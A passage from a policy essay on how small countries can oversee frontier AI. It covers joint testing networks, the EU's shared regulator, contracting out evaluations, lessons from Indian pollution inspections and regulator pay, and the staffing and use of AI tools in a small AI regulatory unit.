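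But there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the documented role of every member in all three tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya first did grading and later wrote tasks. In the third test, by contrast, the EU's AI Office ran hacking evaluations that others had designed. It was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

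Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. Free computing credits left them as exposed as METR was at OpenAI. The study draws on published documents, so it may miss unpublished work. Adan and colleagues don't claim that Kenya would be unable to repeat the test. One of the two models had freely downloadable weights, so Kenya could presumably run that one with enough computing power.

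An outside regulator couldn't rely on these results. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) identifies the models only as A and B and doesn't name their developers. That was reasonable, because its stated aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. But a government deciding whether to let its tax office use a particular agent would learn only that agents in general often fail.

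The network also gives its smaller members a reason to leave the testing to Britain, as in the example of the two regulators who share inquiries. Some governments would rather build their own capacity. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre, which it hopes will make African businesses less dependent on foreign assessments.

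### Europe's shared regulator and the wider promises

The EU has gone furthest in pooling decisions. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so 27 countries share one regulator for frontier AI, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. This should also reduce favouritism. France, for example, has more reason than Estonia to go easy on Mistral, a French developer.

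Member states can also ask the scientific panel's experts to help with their own enforcement, though they may have to pay for it. This lets countries share expert staff while making their own decisions, much as ECTEL does for its national commissions. The panel has 60 members for 27 countries, or just over two each, and the AI Office needs them too. National offices also need to know enough to ask the experts useful questions.

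Countries outside the EU may benefit from this arrangement, because the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. In principle, a Kenyan regulator could get evidence about an American developer from the Commission that it can't get from the US government.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The promise has no deadlines, so a company that took 83 days to report a breach could still say it had complied. The United States, China, Google and Meta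 didn't sign.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework could create a shared regulator or another peer network, depending on what governments agree to.

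None of these arrangements amounts to reliance. A small country could establish reliance by passing a law that restricts any model the European Commission restricts, unless the country's own regulator decides otherwise. Officials could apply the law without testing anything, and the developer would have to persuade the Commission, which is much harder to pressure than a ten-person regulator.

The country would also inherit the Commission's mistakes and gaps. Unless the Commission published a list of what it had tested, the country could not tell a model the Commission had found acceptable from one it had never evaluated. The Commission also has little reason to check whether a safeguard works in Kiswahili.

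## What a regulator has to be able to do itself

A country that copies the European Commission's restrictions into its own law still needs officials who can tell when the Commission has missed something. They have to decide which questions matter in their country, judge whether the answers are sound, and act on them, but they don't have to repeat the Commission's tests. Regulators can contract out most of the other work.

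### What regulators buy

Nearly all utility regulators, in both rich and poor countries, contract out some of their work, according to Tremolet, who draws on a World Bank survey that 51 agencies answered in 2004. Much of the demand is seasonal. A regulator that resets prices every five years might need 20 analysts for the six months of the review and only five the rest of the time, so hiring for the peak would leave 15 people with little to do for four and a half years.

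A regulator that buys a service also learns what the task really costs, and a contractor who serves several agencies can do it more cheaply than each could alone. The main obstacles are small budgets and a shortage of suppliers. Agencies also worry that a lower price means worse work, but this worry is useful because it makes them think harder about quality than they did when their own staff did the job.

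In the survey, the more developed regulators contract out more, which is odd because they should need the help less. They presumably have more money, but buying expert work also takes skill, because someone has to write the brief and judge the result.

Suppose a careful study costs a consultant 100 and a careless one costs 40. If the regulator can't tell the two reports apart, the careless consultant can bid 50 and win every contract. If the regulator employs someone who spots some of the careless reports and refuses to pay for them, the careless consultant has to recover all its costs from the reports that are accepted, so it must bid more to break even.

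| Share of careless reports the regulator spots | Careless consultant's lowest bid | Careful consultant's lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 160 | 100 |

If the regulator catches more than 60% of bad studies, the careful consultant can underbid careless ones. The regulator never has to produce a study itself, and it can miss a quarter of the bad ones and still get good work. But an employee who also rejects good studies would push up the careful consultant's price, and one who catches only half of the bad ones hardly helps.

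Contracts can also be advisory, where the regulator hears the expert and then decides, or binding, where the expert's decision stands. Tremolet warns that handing over a major decision can bring in scarce skill but make the public less willing to accept the result. Advice can be nearly as binding, though, if outsiders have read it or the firm can appeal. Suppose an evaluator advises a regulator that a model's safeguards are adequate, but the officials doubt it and rule against the developer. On appeal, the developer would show the judge the evaluator's report, and the officials would lose unless they could explain what was wrong with it. Officials who can't do that have in effect left the decision to the evaluator.

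Tremolet recommends long relationships with experts over short visits, because each new consultant has to learn the local situation. A consultant who expects more work also has more to lose from a poor report. But an AI authority has few suppliers to choose from, and most organisations that can test a frontier model would rather keep the developers' goodwill than a small regulator's, because the developers have far more to spend.

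### Knowing where to look

A sense of which firms to inspect is harder to buy. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, whose private auditors had been inventing readings. The experiment helps show how much the judgement of the board's own officials was worth.

The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to get extra inspections and left 479 under the board's usual regime. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a short summary of the design. That comes to about three visits a year. The board's own teams, each with an environmental engineer and a scientist,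 did the inspections, but its officials couldn't choose which plants got the extra ones.

When inspections of plants in India roughly doubled, compliance rose only slightly. Missing equipment wasn't the reason, because most plants had installed the filters and treatment systems the regulator required, and running them would have cut pollution sharply, according to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*.

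The extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. They found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves, and the board rarely punished less polluting plants severely. A moderately dirty plant could be inspected three times a year with little risk of a severe penalty.

When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited some far more than others. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from simulations with a model of the board's behaviour fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that random visits did little.

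This result is compatible with the audit experiment, where random assignment was part of what worked because it stopped plants from picking lenient auditors, as they had been doing. In the inspection experiment, random selection replaced the judgement of officials who knew something useful.

Duflo and colleagues call the board's information on pollution poor and expect that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Officials who are free to choose whom to inspect can also leave their friends alone, and an average gain across 960 plants can't rule out that some did. Jaitly and Shah's complaint that Indian regulators have sweeping powers and few checks applies here too. A sensible compromise is to let officials choose where to look, require them to write down why, and give them much less freedom over the penalty.

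### Pay and levies

Staff develop this kind of judgement only if they stay, and government pay often drives them out. In 2012 the Forum of Indian Regulators, an association made up mainly of electricity commissions, discussed a study of its members' staffing it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte. The commissions paid their staff on government scales. The table, from the Forum's *Minutes of the 13th Annual General Body Meeting* (2012), shows what a person at the bottom of each scale would cost the employer in a year. The years of service come from Deloitte's proposed career path.

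| Level | Regulators on government scales | SEBI | State-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New officer | 0.65 million rupees | 0.81 million | 0.99 million |
| Deputy chief, after 8 years | 0.71 million | 1.55 million | 1.43 million |
| Joint chief, after 13 years | 1.33 million | 1.83 million | 2.01 million |
| Chief or secretary, after 16 years | 1.44 million | 2.31 million | 2.47 million |

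A new officer's starting pay was about 20% below SEBI's. A deputy chief's was less than half of SEBI's, although the gap was smaller near the top of each scale. So the commissions were least competitive for people with about eight years' experience, who know the industry well enough to catch a bad cost estimate and are young enough to move. Many of them could have gone to the state-owned companies. Chairs and members earned the same at every regulator, so the shortfall affected only the staff who did the analysis.

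Deloitte thought a regulator's staff should be at least as good as those of the firms it regulates, and recommended matching pay at the best-paying state-owned companies or, failing that, at other regulators such as SEBI. The forum, which had no power to raise pay itself, agreed that the central electricity commission should ask the government to change its staffing rules, "possibly" by adopting SEBI's pay scales, and then press the states to follow.

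Many other regulators need similar permission. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, more than a quarter of 57 economic regulators in 31 countries had to get the government's approval before hiring anyone. Five in six did at least take part in discussions about their budget or the fee that funds them.

A levy on the industry gives a regulator income that doesn't depend on a minister's annual allocation. The World Bank's *Regulatory Systems and Sector Overview* lists such a levy among the basic design choices, along with whether the regulator can hire from outside the civil service and pay above civil service scales. SEBI, India's securities regulator, has both fee income and its own pay scales.

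If frontier AI developers sold $200 million of services a year in a country, a 1% levy would raise $2 million, enough for about ten people at $200,000 each including overheads. But if one developer made half of those sales, it would supply half of the regulator's budget, and the regulator would hesitate to confront it if doing so might drive it out of the market. The law could reduce this problem by fixing the rate, having the tax office collect the money, and setting up a reserve to cover a year without one large payer.

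No funding rule protects a regulator from the government that wrote the rule. Gujarat's pollution board lost almost a third of its posts while its workload was growing. A single decision can disperse a team with good judgement about an industry, and assembling another takes years. A regulator can limit the damage by recording what it knows, such as which of each firm's claims turned out to be wrong, so that a rebuilt office doesn't have to start from nothing.

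### A unit of five to twenty people

African electricity regulators typically had 30 to 60 staff, according to *Human Resource Constraints for Electricity Regulation in Developing Countries* (2009), and they oversee a fairly settled technology. An AI unit could be smaller only by leaving nearly all the testing to others, and it would still need to do four jobs itself.

| Job | What five people could do | What twenty people could add |
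|---|---|---|
| Write the audit's questions | Adapt a published list and add local concerns, such as safety in the country's languages | Write their own criteria and keep a small private set of test questions |
| Read reports critically | Read every audit report on the main developers' major models | Compare them with incident reports, and visit the auditors |
| Commission rechecks | Pay for one or two a year | Pay for several, and rerun simple tests themselves |
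| Impose consequences | Order corrections and fine, with outside lawyers for appeals | Separate the people who investigate from those who decide |

The five might be two people who have tested models, someone who has audited companies, a lawyer, and a head who signs the decisions. One tester would be too few. If each tester has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, a unit with one has a 30% chance of losing all its technical knowledge that year, a unit with two has a 9% chance, and a unit with four has less than a 1% chance. Testers who are friends may leave together, so the real risk for units with more than one is probably higher.

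Two testers could keep up with the reports on new models. If six developers each release four major models a year and each report takes three weeks to read carefully, the reading would take 72 weeks a year, or about 80% of two people's time. That would leave little time to write questions, so the unit would have to skim the reports on minor releases or use another country's notes.

A unit that can afford few rechecks has to choose them well, as the board's inspectors did. With only a handful of developers to oversee, it would mostly be choosing which claims to recheck. For example, an audit report might make 40 claims, three of them false, when the unit can pay someone to recheck only four.

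| How the unit picks four claims | Chance of finding at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| At random | 28% |
| From ten that its testers find suspicious, if two of the false claims are among them | 67% |
| Three from the suspicious ten and one at random from the rest | 55% |

Letting the testers choose which claims to recheck more than doubles the chance of catching a false one. Using one recheck on a random claim lowers that chance by 12 percentage points, but it means a developer can't count on an ordinary-looking claim escaping a recheck. Over several years, the random rechecks would also show the testers what they tend to miss. If the testers were no better than chance at spotting doubtful claims, the unit should pick at random.

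A contractor can do any of the testing behind these rechecks, but it can't issue a fine and shouldn't decide its size. The unit has to be able to write a decision that a judge can follow, stating what the developer claimed, what the recheck found, how large a difference chance could explain, and which rule the developer broke. The lawyer who writes it needs to understand the testers' reasoning, because a lawyer with only the contractor's summary will struggle to answer hard questions.

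In a unit of five people, the official who investigates will often also advise on the penalty, an arrangement Jaitly and Shah object to. SEBI had more than 600 staff in 2012, enough for separate investigation and enforcement departments. A small unit could send its proposed penalties to a panel from another regulator, such as the competition authority. The panel would not need to know about AI to check whether the unit had treated two developers alike.

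### What AI tools add

AI tools make a small unit more useful than it would have been a few years ago. They can list every unsupported claim in a 200-page report, compare a developer's new safety framework with last year's, and write the code to rerun a published test on a model with freely downloadable weights. But they make mistakes, as METR's agents did at OpenAI, and someone has to know enough to notice them.

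Tools can also weaken the protection a skilled reader gives. In the consultants example, the careless consultant loses because it can't predict which reports the regulator will reject. If the regulator relies on a public model to find weak reports, the consultant can run its draft through the same model and polish it until the model flags no faults. The regulator may then see nothing wrong with the report, and its chance of spotting careless work could fall well below the 60% it needs. Keeping the regulator's instructions to the model private would help a little, but a person who thinks of an unexpected question helps more.

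The best tools also come from the firms that the unit oversees, as METR found when it depended on OpenAI for its computing credits. For documents that contain no trade secrets, a unit could run a second developer's model and have a person look wherever the two disagree. This catches fewer errors than it seems to, because models that learned from similar data tend to miss the same things. If each model misses 20 of 100 flaws, both will miss only about four if their mistakes are unrelated, but might miss 15 if they learned from similar data.

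Staff who only read an AI tool's summaries will also lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. The unit could have its testers read one report in five in full before they look at the tool's notes. This would keep the testers in practice and help the unit check the tool. If the testers found ten serious flaws in a batch and the tool had flagged six of them, the unit would know roughly how much to trust it on the other four-fifths of the reports.
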